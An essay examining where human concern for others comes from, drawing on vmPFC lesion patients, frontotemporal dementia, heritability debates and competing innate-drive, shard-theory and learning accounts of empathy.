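# Where Prosocial Motivation Comes From: Evidence from Brain Damage, Dementia, Williams Syndrome and Oxytocin

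## What can brain damage and disease tell us about why people care?

Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits someone else, whatever the reason for it. It includes helping a stranger with a pram, and also giving to charity to impress the neighbours. Psychologists study its origins in children and other animals. Neurologists study patients whose behaviour towards other people changed after an injury or illness while much of the rest of the mind stayed the same.

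The best-known modern patient is known by the initials EVR. He was a comptroller at a home-building firm, prudent at work and at home. When he was 35, surgery for a brain tumour damaged the lower part of both his frontal lobes. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) report in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that he then became too unreliable to keep a job, started a business that went bankrupt, lost his marriage, had a brief relationship with a disreputable partner and ended up living with his parents. He still did as well as other people, or better, on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and planning. Eslinger and Damasio, who described him in 1985, named his condition "acquired sociopathy".

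Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), a degenerative disease of the frontal and temporal lobes, can do something similar more slowly. Its first signs are changes in conduct, including loss of empathy. According to *Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk*, people with bvFTD may understand what they are doing, and occasionally admit that it was wrong, yet still break legal and moral rules.

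If a person can stop acting as if others mattered while keeping his intelligence and at least some knowledge of right and wrong, then something besides intelligence and knowledge contributed to his earlier behavior. EVR seems to have had trouble working out what anything was worth, and this may have caused his social failures, rather than a loss of kindness in particular. He could take hours to decide where to have dinner. *Economic and social values in the brain* (2023), a review of patients with similar damage, quotes the original description of him driving to each restaurant to see how busy it was and still failing to choose.

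The dispute is about what the "something else" is. An innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that makes some situations rewarding or unpleasant before any learning about them. Hunger is the uncontroversial example. On the drive account, caring about others depends on innate drives specific to social life. On the learning account, people come to care through general learning, from rewards and experience that are not specifically prosocial. On a mixed account, a few crude innate social rewards train a general learning system, which then builds prosocial values.

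### Four things that "prosocial" runs together

Suppose a colleague is crying at the next desk. Someone who goes over to her has noticed that she is upset, knows that decent people ask what is wrong, wants her to feel better, and gets up. People can have some of these four things without the others. A good con artist notices how people feel without wishing them well, a dutiful person may follow the norm without feeling any warmth, and many people wish others well but don't act on it.

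Psychologists divide prosociality in slightly different ways. The subtitle of *The emergence of human prosociality* divides it into feelings, concerns and norms. *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* distinguishes sharing another person's feeling, working out what is in that person's mind, and empathic concern, which is the motivation to make that person better off. Sharing a feeling does not guarantee concern. Newborn babies cry when they hear another baby cry, but this is not a wish to help, and an adult who catches someone's distress may leave the room. According to *How helping others helps us*, heightened activity in the brain regions for shared feeling may reflect either concern for the other person or one's own discomfort, so brain scans do not settle which is present.

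Failing to notice what others feel is the problem most easily mistaken for not caring. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, 20 patients with lower frontal damage much like EVR's were worse than 23 healthy volunteers at reading emotion from nonverbal expression, while nine patients with damage higher up and further to the side were not. Schneider and Koenigs describe later work in which patients with similar lower frontal damage looked less at the eyes in photographs of faces, and recognised emotions better when experimenters told them to look there. Such patients may therefore seem cold to their families partly because they look less at people's eyes.

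Prosocial motivation is hard to measure because researchers can observe it only through action. They usually measure it as willingness to give something, such as effort or money, so that someone else benefits. But a patient who has become apathetic will not make an effort for anyone, including himself, so this measure means little without a matching measure of what he will do for himself.

### The anatomy

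EVR's damage was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Many researchers think that this region puts the value of different options on a common scale, so that a person can weigh a meal against a sum of money. *Economic and social values in the brain* considers whether, in social choices, the same neurons also handle the value of fairness or of another person's welfare, or whether a separate population does. Schneider and Koenigs stress that researchers do not all use the same borders for the vmPFC, and that two patients in the same study can have overlapping but distinct damage. Its subregions also matter, especially the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex (sgACC, or area 25) at the back, which researchers link to learning what rewards other people.

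The amygdala, deep in the temporal lobe, attaches emotional significance to what a person perceives. Adolphs, Baron-Cohen and Tranel, in *Impaired Recognition of Social Emotions following Amygdala Damage*, include social significance in its role. The insula, a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, represents the state of the body, and its front part is active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. The striatum, below the cortex, receives signals from dopamine neurons about prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. These signals drive learning. The hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain, regulates hunger, temperature, sex and parenting, and makes the hormone oxytocin, so it is an obvious place to look for innate social drives, if they exist.

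### How researchers reason from damage

Researchers cannot ethically damage a healthy person's brain to see what stops working, so they rely on natural experiments, events outside their control that change one thing for some people and not for others. Here the event is a lesion, an area of damaged tissue. Lesions in the vmPFC usually result from tumour surgery, burst aneurysms, strokes or head injuries. Brain scans can show that activity in a region rises while someone decides to give money away, but not that the decision depends on that activity. If people with damage to the region stop giving, that is evidence that the decision does depend on it.

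When damage to a brain region impairs an ability, the damage was sufficient to cause the impairment. Joutsa, Lipsman and colleagues (2023) point out in *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* that damage elsewhere may cause the same impairment. For example, amnesia can follow lesions outside the hippocampus, the structure most associated with memory. The impairment also suggests that the region was necessary for the ability in the healthy brain. It gives no reason to think the region was sufficient, since the region may carry out only one of many steps the ability requires.

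Some neuroscientists doubt even the claim of necessity. Grobstein, quoted in *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses*, argued that damage in one place can stop healthy circuits elsewhere from doing what they are able to do. He thought that if a patient lacks a region and still shows a behaviour, this proves the remaining circuits are sufficient for it, but that lesions can never prove a circuit necessary. The paper is less strict and allows an inference of necessity where the effect of the damage neither changes over time nor varies from person to person, though few findings about social behaviour are that stable.

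Researchers put more weight on a dissociation, a pattern in which damage impairs one ability and spares another. For example, patients might work as hard as anyone to earn money for themselves but less hard when the money goes to a stranger. This could happen simply because working for strangers is more easily disrupted by any kind of damage. A double dissociation addresses that objection by adding patients with damage elsewhere who show the reverse pattern. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook example of speech. Damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it, so neither ability can simply be the harder one.

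Even a clean double dissociation in adults leaves open whether caring is innate or learned, and this matters more for the present dispute than any statistical worry. A stroke sometimes destroys an adult's ability to read but leaves speech, and even writing, intact. Writing is roughly five thousand years old, too recent for a reading circuit to have evolved, so the tissue those patients lost must have become specialised through learning. The same could be true of caring. A patient who lost only his concern for others would show that this concern had its own machinery in his adult brain, but he might have acquired that machinery by growing up among people.

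Good studies also need lesion controls, patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, because a haemorrhage or an operation and its aftermath can affect people wherever the damage is. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024), in *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, compared 25 patients with vmPFC damage with 15 lesion controls and 40 healthy people. Most of the damage in both patient groups came from the same kind of bleed, so if only the vmPFC patients behave differently, the location of their damage is the most likely reason.

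Lesion mapping takes the comparison down to single points. Researchers outline each patient's damage on a scan, fit all the scans to one standard brain and divide that brain into small cubes called voxels. At every voxel they sort the patients into those with damage there and those without, and compare the two sets of behaviour scores, usually with a t-test:

t = (mean score with damage − mean score without damage) ÷ standard error of the difference

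With thousands of such tests, some voxels will look important by chance, so researchers correct for the number of tests. They also correct for lesion size, since a large lesion is more likely to include any given voxel. The resulting map shows where damage is associated with the deficit. Moore, Demeyere and colleagues (2023), in *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research*, add that the method can't detect a link in areas where too few patients have damage. Lockwood and colleagues tested only voxels that were damaged in at least five patients.

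### The Donkey Kong transistor

A machine that people already understand shows most clearly how far this reasoning can go wrong. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a simulation of the chip in an old Atari games console and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time to see whether three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred left stopped only one game when removed.

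Breaking some of these transistors stops Donkey Kong but not the other games. Each does a simple job, such as helping to add binary digits, that Donkey Kong happens to require and the other games do not. The game itself is a program on a cartridge, which nobody touched. The logic of dissociation would class these as Donkey Kong transistors, but a game can stop when a transistor breaks without being stored in it.

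The psychologist Richard Gregory, in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, points out that removing a part from a radio may make it howl, even if the part's function was not to suppress howling. The remaining parts now form a different system and work differently in it. Likewise, a patient who becomes rude after a brain injury has not necessarily lost a mechanism that restrained rudeness.

Lesion studies can still be useful. Jonas and Kording say their experiment would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Similarly, research on caring should use tasks that differ in only one respect, such as who gets the money.

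### Where the evidence can mislead

Brain damage is harder to interpret than damage to the chip, partly because it rarely stops at an anatomical border. Strokes follow blood vessels, so neighbouring tissue tends to die together, and if two regions are always damaged together, no analysis can tell their functions apart. Head injuries tear nerve fibres across much of the brain. Even within the vmPFC, the location of the damage varies with its cause. Tumours tend to damage areas further forward and on both sides, while burst aneurysms tend to damage areas further back, often on one side, so two studies of "vmPFC patients" may involve rather different injuries.

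A lesion can also cut the connection between two healthy regions. Since lesions at many different points can sever the same tract, a voxel-by-voxel test may find nothing. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* lists reports of personality changes like EVR's after damage well outside the vmPFC, including in the temporal lobes and the hypothalamus. Caring may depend on a circuit that runs through all these places, or different injuries may produce similar-looking misconduct for different reasons. The four-part division is useful in the second case.

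Compensation can hide a region's importance. A slow-growing tumour gives the rest of the brain time to adapt before surgery, and other regions involved in valuation, such as the striatum, may compensate for a damaged vmPFC. So a patient's good behaviour is weaker evidence than it seems that the damaged region is unimportant.

Lockwood and colleagues note that most earlier studies of vmPFC damage were single cases or had fewer than ten patients. Healthy people differ a lot in what they will do for a stranger, so in a group of eight, a couple of patients who were stingy before the damage can account for the result.

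Claims that brain damage made people kinder need particular suspicion. Everyone in a lesion study has damage somewhere, so patients whose damage missed the important region will look better than the rest, and the damage they do have will seem to have helped. Moore and colleagues conclude that researchers should never take such a pattern as evidence that damage caused an improvement. That rule may be too strict, since Joutsa and colleagues cite patients whose tremor or addiction went away after a stroke or similar injury. But those patients improved compared with their own earlier state, which is much better evidence than a comparison between patients.

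The patient's age at injury affects what we can learn from brain damage. EVR had decades of ordinary social life before his, so cases like his can show what people need to keep caring about others, but not how they start. Children injured before learning much about other people can provide evidence about how caring starts. Comparing them with adults is imperfect, because a young brain reorganises more readily and an injured child also has a different upbringing.

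### Four sources of evidence

People with vmPFC damage, some injured as adults and some as children, come closest to a textbook natural experiment. BvFTD is less tidy. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as damaging the vmPFC, the insula and the front of the temporal lobes, and it does so in people who have had most of a lifetime to learn to care. Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which about 26 to 28 genes on chromosome 7 are missing, makes the brain different from the start and brings a strong attraction to other people. Of the four, only oxytocin, a hormone and brain signalling molecule involved in birth, nursing and social behaviour, allows deliberate experiments, because researchers can give it to some volunteers and a placebo to others.

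## How could a brain come to care about other people?

A newborn baby does not know what another person is. Decades later, news that a friend's mother has died can upset her for a week. The drive, learning and mixed accounts differ on how much of that change evolution specified in advance. Evidence from patients can help decide between them only where they make different predictions, and to derive those predictions we need to know how each account would work in a brain.

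Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has written the most detailed version of the drive account. He took up the question because he wants future AI systems to care about people.

### Steering and learning

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes (2024) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts life more or less untrained and learns from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem (the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord), consists of genetically specified circuits. It supplies the innate drives, which make pain unpleasant and make food rewarding when someone is hungry. It doesn't represent restaurants or recipes, but people learn about those and come to want some of them because they have led to food.

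It is easier to explain how a brain comes to care about food, because the tongue and stomach send signals straight to the brainstem. No sense organ detects that a friend is lonely. Suppose Jun tells a man that Xiu thinks he is cute. The news may delight him, while the same news about Fang may not interest him. He hears similar sounds in the same voice both times, so his reactions differ only because of concepts he has learned. Those concepts are patterns of activity in neurons, probably different neurons in each person, and nothing labels what each pattern represents. How, then, can circuits fixed by the genes respond to the right ones? Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem.

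Young geese solve a simple version of this problem. About 13 to 16 hours after hatching, a gosling fixes on a conspicuous object and afterwards follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but it can be a boot or a box. A gosling could do this by starting with a crude innate detector for mother-like things and then learning what its own mother looks like. Byrnes thinks that human social instincts also use crude detectors to train much better ones.

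### A circuit for compassion and spite

Byrnes's proposed circuit starts with detectors in the brainstem that respond to human faces, voices and ways of walking. He compares them to a spider detector, which also goes off at a centipede and misses an odd-looking spider that keeps still. When a detector fires, it switches on a signal he calls "thinking of a conspecific" (a member of the same species). He guesses the signal is somewhere in the hypothalamus.

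The detectors alone would work only when somebody was there to see or hear. But small groups of neurons, mostly in the amygdala and parts of the striatum, learn to predict the signal from whatever the cortex is representing at the time, and their prediction can then switch the signal on. This is why someone who fears spiders feels a jolt when told there is one behind him. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the signal for a person.

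The brain also needs to register how the other person feels, in a form that innate circuits can use. Byrnes proposes that it does this with a predictor trained on a person's own feelings. Throughout the day, a woman's experience trains this predictor to link her cortex's representation of stress to actual stress in her body. When she notices her colleague Zoe, the conspecific signal briefly draws her attention away from her own body. Her cortex is now focused on Zoe, so any feeling it represents at that moment is probably Zoe's, and the predictor passes it to the steering subsystem. This takes a fraction of a second, during which the predictor stops learning. Otherwise, it would gradually stop responding to Zoe's stress, because no stress in the woman's own body follows.

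Whether Zoe's distress then feels bad or good depends on a setting that runs from friend to enemy. At the friendly end, another person's pleasure is rewarding and her displeasure is unpleasant, which amounts to compassion. At the hostile end, these reactions reverse, which amounts to spite. Byrnes leaves open most of what determines the setting, but suspects that people move towards "friend" when they bring good things, such as food to someone hungry. The strength of the reaction depends on arousal, the momentary jump in alertness when someone important comes into view. A person may feel equally friendly towards her neighbour and her boss but react much more strongly to her boss's moods.

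Byrnes presents all this as a wiring diagram. A product is a simplification of it, but shows how the parts combine:

social reward = person × feeling × friend × arousal

Here "person" is 1 when the conspecific signal is on and 0 when it is off. "Feeling" runs from −1 for misery to +1 for delight, "friend" runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a close friend, and "arousal" is zero or more. With invented numbers:

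| Situation | Person | Feeling | Friend | Arousal | Social reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is miserable | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| The same friend, after some help | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A friendly boss is miserable | 1 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.8 |
| A rival is miserable | 1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| The friend is still miserable, but out of mind | 0 | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

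Helping the friend raises the reward from −0.4 to 0.1. But if the effort subtracts 0.3, the helper ends up at −0.2, whereas forgetting about the friend would have left her at 0. So someone with a working drive for compassion might still change the subject instead of helping. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks one reason people stay and help is that they want others to think well of them.

He attributes the wish to be admired to the same circuit. Eye contact triggers the circuit strongly, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. The pleasure that the circuit rewards is therefore often their pleasure in that person. Someone whose circuit responds mainly to eye contact and direct address would grow up wanting to be admired more than wanting other people to be happy. This makes the drive account harder to test, because two people could behave equally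 well from different motives.

The product also oversimplifies arousal, since Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself unless there are clear signs that things are going well. He describes the division into two subsystems as "rock-solid in my mind" but the particular circuit as speculative, and nobody has yet found its neurons. He published a revised version of the proposal as a preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, in May 2026.

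Animal experiments don't show that the circuit exists either. Rats will release another rat from a trap, but only if they are on friendly terms with it, which is what the circuit would produce. However, Byrnes points out that rats may simply find a happy squeak rewarding. That drive would be much cruder than the one he proposes, and would not require a rat to represent what another rat feels.

### Values grown from crude rewards

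Shard theory, which the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope put forward in 2022, requires only crude drives of this kind. It begins with a stricter version of the symbol grounding problem. Turner argues that genes can attach a circuit to the eye because the nerve cells at the back of the eye are in a predictable place. They cannot attach one to the concept of death, or of one's family, because each brain builds those concepts for itself and where it stores them varies.

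The concept of a person might end up in roughly the same spot in everyone's brain, in which case evolution could wire a circuit to that spot. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so the circuit would miss the concept in them, and they would lack whatever part of caring depended on it. He put the chance that evolution had nevertheless found a way to detect thoughts about other people at under 4 per cent.

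If genes can't specify a value, experience has to build it. Turner and Pope give the example of a baby who drinks some apple juice. An innate sugar circuit delivers a reward, which strengthens whatever the baby did just before, such as reaching for the pouch. Once she can keep track of things behind her, the reward also strengthens turning round to look for juice and, later, making plans to get some. The result is a bundle of tendencies to seek juice, strongest in situations like those where juice has turned up before. Turner and Pope call this bundle a shard, and in their theory a person's values are a large collection of shards. The baby learns to seek juice rather than the reward signal because she had juice in mind when the reward arrived. They think this is why few adults would want a wire in the brain that stimulated the sugar circuit directly.

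Caring could grow in the same way. Suppose one innate circuit makes smiles rewarding and another draws attention to large eyes. A child would learn that comforting people and sharing toys tend to produce smiles, and over the years she would develop tendencies to look after others. These tendencies should be strongest face to face, because that is where she was rewarded. Turner and Pope use this to explain why most people would ruin a pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the price of the shoes to save a child far away.

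Byrnes's product predicts the same behaviour as this neat explanation, since a child far away barely raises anyone's arousal. Shard theory also has a gap where Byrnes's theory is strongest. Turner and Pope consider someone who sends a drunken text message and is embarrassed about it the next day. They say they don't know what in his brain delivers the penalty. A smile detector won't explain it, because nobody else is in the room. Byrnes's trained predictors could at least allow the thought of the recipient's face to trigger the penalty.

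With a smile detector to start things off, shard theory is a mixed account.

### Does heritability settle it?

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that shard theory gives genes far too small a role. He cited evidence on heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that genetic differences account for. Researchers often estimate it by comparing how strongly a trait correlates between identical twins and between fraternal twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary, so doubling the difference between the two correlations gives a rough estimate. If identical twins' scores for kindness correlated at 0.50 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.30, heritability would be about 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40.

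Measured heritabilities are often about that size. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found an average heritability of 0.49 and typically very little effect of growing up in the same family. Another analysis found a heritability of about 0.40 for personality traits, including agreeableness, which goes with friendliness and compassion. Heritability also often rises with age. One study found that the heritability of prosocial behaviour increased between the ages of two and seven. Miller argues that if genes merely set up some simple rewards before birth, heritability should fall as experience accumulates.

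Pope replied that he roughly guessed genes explain about half of the variation in a trait, including values, and that shard theory is about how they do it. Turner noted that mathematical ability is heritable, yet he doubts that evolution built a circuit for it. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain regions learn, or how their neurons are first connected. On the point about age, Byrnes answered that people with different innate rewards gradually find the ideas and company that suit them. A child whose genes dispose her to like authoritarian politics won't hold authoritarian opinions before she has encountered them.

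Heritability is a poor guide to what genes build. Genes give almost everyone two legs, but the heritability of leg number is close to zero because most people with one leg lost the other through accident or illness. Similarly, a twin study would hardly detect a compassion circuit that was much the same in everyone. Conversely, kindness could be highly heritable because genes affect fearfulness or general sensitivity to reward. Miller's figures would refute the claim that genes barely affect what people value, but Turner and Pope don't make that claim.

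### Empathy without a special circuit

Some researchers think the explanation doesn't need even a smile detector. In *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people learn to share other people's feelings. She separates the automatic process of catching someone's emotion from slower thinking about what the emotion means and what to do. The automatic part, she says, comes from ordinary associative learning, which is also how a dog learns to connect the sound of a tin opener with dinner. A crying baby feels distress while hearing its own cries, and after enough repetition, the sound of someone else crying brings on distress too.

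Faces are harder, because a baby can't see her own. Other people make up for this by copying her. In the studies that Heyes cites, Western infants spent about 65 per cent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. During those periods infant and adult matched each other's behaviour about once a minute, and in 79 per cent of cases the adult had copied the baby. Older children and adults also learn from situations where everyone feels the same thing at once, as a football crowd does when the home side misses a penalty.

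The best evidence for Heyes's view comes from rats. A rat that sees another rat receive an electric shock freezes, but only if it has had shocks itself. An innate response to another animal's fear should not need that experience. Heyes also cites the finding that the children of depressed mothers, who get less of this copying, are less empathic. This evidence is weaker because these children also share their mothers' genes and live with the other effects of the illness.

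Newborn babies cry at the sound of crying within three days of birth, and Heyes counts this as evidence for her view that the response is learned. Three days is a short time to learn anything, but the association is simple and newborns get plenty of practice. A study that tested more than 100 infants on 11 gestures, at four ages between one and nine weeks, found no sign of newborns' supposed ability to imitate faces. Heyes accepts that genes contribute to differences in empathy, but says that twin studies don't separate catching feelings from recognising and interpreting them, so they cannot show that genes help people catch feelings.

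Heyes's theory explains how one person's misery can make another person feel bad, but not why the second person would want to relieve it. Heyes says that the interpreting stage can lead someone to comfort the sufferer or to make things worse. Byrnes thinks that people represent each other's feelings by default. Both could be right if learning produces the shared feeling and an innate drive produces the wish to help.

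Beren Millidge, who writes about neuroscience and AI, goes further and tries to explain the wish itself through general learning. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), he points out that nobody can try every situation to see how rewarding it is, so the brain has to estimate the value of new situations from their similarity to old ones. "I am getting a hug" and "my brother is getting a hug" have a lot in common, so a child who likes hugs should also attach some value to her brother's. Millidge thinks evolution could build the rest of our concern for others from this spillover, even though it is a kind of mistake.

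Millidge predicts from this that people will feel more for those who resemble them, and more for closely related species than for distant ones, and he says that they do. He also predicts that almost all mammals will show some empathy, and that psychopaths will have other problems besides a lack of empathy, because the fault would lie in how the brain estimates value. Psychopaths do tend to be reckless and bad at learning from punishment. But the preference for similar people doesn't favour Millidge's account in particular, since a friend-or-enemy setting could easily produce it, and so could Heyes's associations.

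In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes uses tofu and feta to explain why he thinks the argument fails. The two look alike and are eaten the same way, but an adult who has tasted both doesn't like feta just because he likes tofu. By the same reasoning, someone who enjoys eating tofu has no reason to enjoy seeing another person eat it, because he has learned that he stays hungry when someone else eats.

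A made-up example shows how fast this correction could happen. Suppose a hug is worth 1 to a toddler, and spillover leads her brain to expect 0.6 when her brother gets one. She receives 0, so the prediction error is −0.6. If learning removes a tenth of the remaining error each time, the expected value falls to about 0.21 after ten of her brother's hugs and 0.07 after twenty. Any ordinary learning rule will push the value in this direction. Byrnes allows that a small child may feel the spillover for a while, and that thoughts about one's own happiness and other people's will always overlap to some degree, but he denies that the overlap alone can keep anyone motivated.

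In the comments on his essay, Millidge answered that people do harden as they see more of other people's pain and pleasure. Where they don't, he suggested, the brain may check whether the person is a friend or an enemy and then deliver a real reward that depends on the result. This saves the theory by adding something very like Byrnes's circuit. I think Byrnes has the better argument about adults.

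Learning could still explain why people care about others if caring keeps being rewarded. One reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that in a very social species the welfare of others does predict one's own, first because children depend on their parents, and later because being nice to people nearly always benefits them. There would then be no error for learning to correct. Byrnes disagreed. He wrote that he gave up his childhood religion, bedtime and hobbies when his circumstances changed, so if he had learned to care about his parents in the same way, he should have stopped once he could support himself. This is a good objection to the idea that caring is a habit left over from childhood, but it is weaker if kindness keeps bringing rewards from friends and colleagues throughout life.

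Some experiments support this kind of learning. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* describes four online experiments with 1,500 American adults, in which participants' winnings depended on another individual's state of mind. Participants came to care more about someone whose happiness had earned them money. According to USC Dornsife, the college whose psychologists ran the experiments, the effect was subtle but outlasted the payments. This counts slightly against Byrnes's view, since he would expect the effect to fade as people kept seeing the happiness without getting the money. The experiments show that reward can increase concern for others, but the participants were adults who already had such concern, and learning may not be able to create it from nothing.

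### One currency or two?

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the vmPFC uses the same neurons for social value as for everything else. Christian Ruff and Ernst Fehr described the two views in 2014. On the common-currency view, the same neurons handle both, and other regions only supply the information about, say, a friend's good fortune. On the other view, social value has its own neurons, which may be mixed in among the rest and work in much the same way.

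Lockwood, Apps and Chang, in *Is There a 'Social' Brain?* (2020), argue that "social" can mean different things here. They borrow a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the goal of a process from the algorithm that achieves it and from the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Take the standard rule for learning from reward:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

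A woman learning which of two buttons earns money for a stranger might use this same rule, as she would for herself, but with different neurons. Then only the neurons would be specifically social. Alternatively, the same neurons might follow a different rule when the money goes to someone else, in which case the rule would be specifically social. Another 2020 review, *Breaking human social decision making into multiple components*, concluded that social decisions involve several computations at once in different brain regions, and that researchers still had to find out how and where the brain combines them.

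Whether the brain uses a common currency or separate neurons doesn't settle whether the learning account or the drive account is right. Experience can give a skill its own brain tissue, as it does with reading, and innate social rewards could feed into a common currency. In Byrnes's model they do, because the steering subsystem turns a friend's relief into the same general kind of signal as a meal.

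### What each account predicts

Byrnes, Turner and Pope all hold that the cortex learns from scratch, guided by rewards that the genes specify. By "from scratch" they mean that the fine connections start out more or less random. Byrnes stresses that the large-scale wiring is innate. The three differ on how specific the social rewards are. Turner and Pope call the innate circuitry "crude" and think something like a smile detector is enough. Byrnes objects to the word "crude". He thinks describing the innate rewards would take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult wants, and that some of the code for the innate rewards deals with how other people feel.

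The three accounts agree about the cortex, so some of the most striking clinical evidence can't be used to choose between them. On all three, an adult's concern for her sister depends on what she has learned about her sister and on learned estimates of what matters, so damage to the regions that hold this learning should make her care less. Damage to the hypothalamus or brainstem, where the innate drives should be, would provide a better test. Without such cases, it would help to know details such as whether other learned values disappear along with concern for others, and whether simple pleasure in company remains after that concern is gone.

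The predictions below are inferences from the mechanisms. Those in the last column follow from all three accounts, so finding them true decides nothing.

| Condition | Drive account | Learning account | Mixed account | Shared prediction (decides nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage in adulthood | Concern falls, but innate reactions to someone in visible distress survive | Concern falls along with other learned values, unless experience had given it tissue of its own | Concern falls, but simple pleasure in smiles and company survives | Adults with the damage care less about others |
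| vmPFC damage in childhood | Some concern develops anyway, because the drives are intact and can train other parts of the cortex | Concern develops as badly as other values that depend on learning from reward | Liking for company develops, but mature concern develops badly | Social behaviour develops abnormally |
| bvFTD | Concern disappears early if the disease reaches the innate circuits or their connections, even while other values last | Concern fades at about the same rate as other values learned in similar ways | Mature concern disappears before simple social pleasures do | People who used to care stop caring |
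| Williams syndrome | The missing genes can strengthen a social drive directly; if that drive is compassion, costly helping increases too | The sociability results from general changes, for example in fear, attention or learning | Attraction to people appears early, but helping depends on what the person goes on to learn | The missing genes change social behaviour |
| Oxytocin | A dose makes people care more straight away, at least about friends | A dose alters learning or attention in general, so it affects non-social tasks as well | A dose makes other people more noticeable or rewarding, and its effect on helping varies with personal history | A dose changes some social behaviour |

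## What do adults lose when the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is damaged?

In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of Phineas Gage's head. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, found that he had become foul-mouthed and wrote that he showed "but little deference for his fellows". Harlow also noticed that Gage had become a poor judge of money and would have turned down $1,000 for a few pebbles he had picked up from an old river bed. *Economic and social values in the brain* compares these notes with the original report on patient EVR, who put all his savings into a partnership with a man his old firm had fired, despite warnings from his family and friends.

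Gage was rude to people and EVR trusted the wrong ones, but both also had trouble valuing things that had little to do with people. Later studies of groups of patients have also found both social and nonsocial problems. The damage may therefore take away concern for others, or something more general that concern for others depends on.

### Moral knowledge survives

Saver and Damasio reported in 1991 that a patient with acquired sociopathy could still recall social knowledge and reason with it, so these patients have not simply forgotten how to behave. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, then showed how social knowledge might guide someone who no longer has the usual feelings.

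The researchers tested six patients who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides of the brain as adults, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated each patient's empathy, embarrassment and guilt in daily life, based on interviews and family reports. Five of the six got the worst possible rating on all three. Disturbing or erotic pictures make most people's palms sweat slightly, but all six patients had an abnormally weak response. Their IQs ranged from 84 to 143.

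Everyone then read 50 short stories and said whether they would do what each one proposed. In 21 of the stories, the act meant treating someone in an emotionally repellent way. Eight of these were easy to decide, such as whether to abandon one's baby to avoid the burden of looking after it, and the patients refused every time, as nearly everyone else did. The other 13 were hard to decide, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people. In these 13, the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times those of either comparison group.

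Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two rules they still knew, one against harming people and one in favour of saving as many as possible. Abandoning a baby breaks the first rule and saves nobody, so the answer is clear. When the rules conflict, most people recoil from the act itself, while the patients choose whatever saves more people. This explains the results well, but a patient who says "yes" to smothering the baby could care less about the baby or more about everybody else. The families' reports make the second unlikely.

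*Economic and social values in the brain* reports later work in which patients with vmPFC damage favoured sacrificing one person to save several, whether the harm was direct or not. This contradicts part of the original 2007 finding, in which patients answered normally when the harm was less direct, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person. Patients with vmPFC damage also judge other people's actions more by the outcome and less by whether the harm was intended.

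These dilemmas were hypothetical, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that we do not know what the patients would have done in reality. The answers are better evidence of what survives the damage, since they show that adults can lose most of their guilt and empathy and still know that abandoning a baby is wrong.

### Games with real money

Economic games involve real choices, though usually small ones. In the dictator game, a player divides money with a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the split, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to send back.

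Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients with Damage*, had six patients with vmPFC damage play all three. The patients gave away less than the comparison group and were less trustworthy. The researchers fitted a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. In its standard form:

value = own money − guilt × (amount ahead of the other player) − envy × (amount behind)

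Suppose a dictator has £10. Each pound she gives away reduces her lead by £2, so giving is worth it to her only if her guilt weight is above 0.5. Across all the games, the patients' guilt weight was abnormally low. They chose no more erratically than other people and had normal expectations of what others would do, so misunderstanding the other players does not explain their stinginess.

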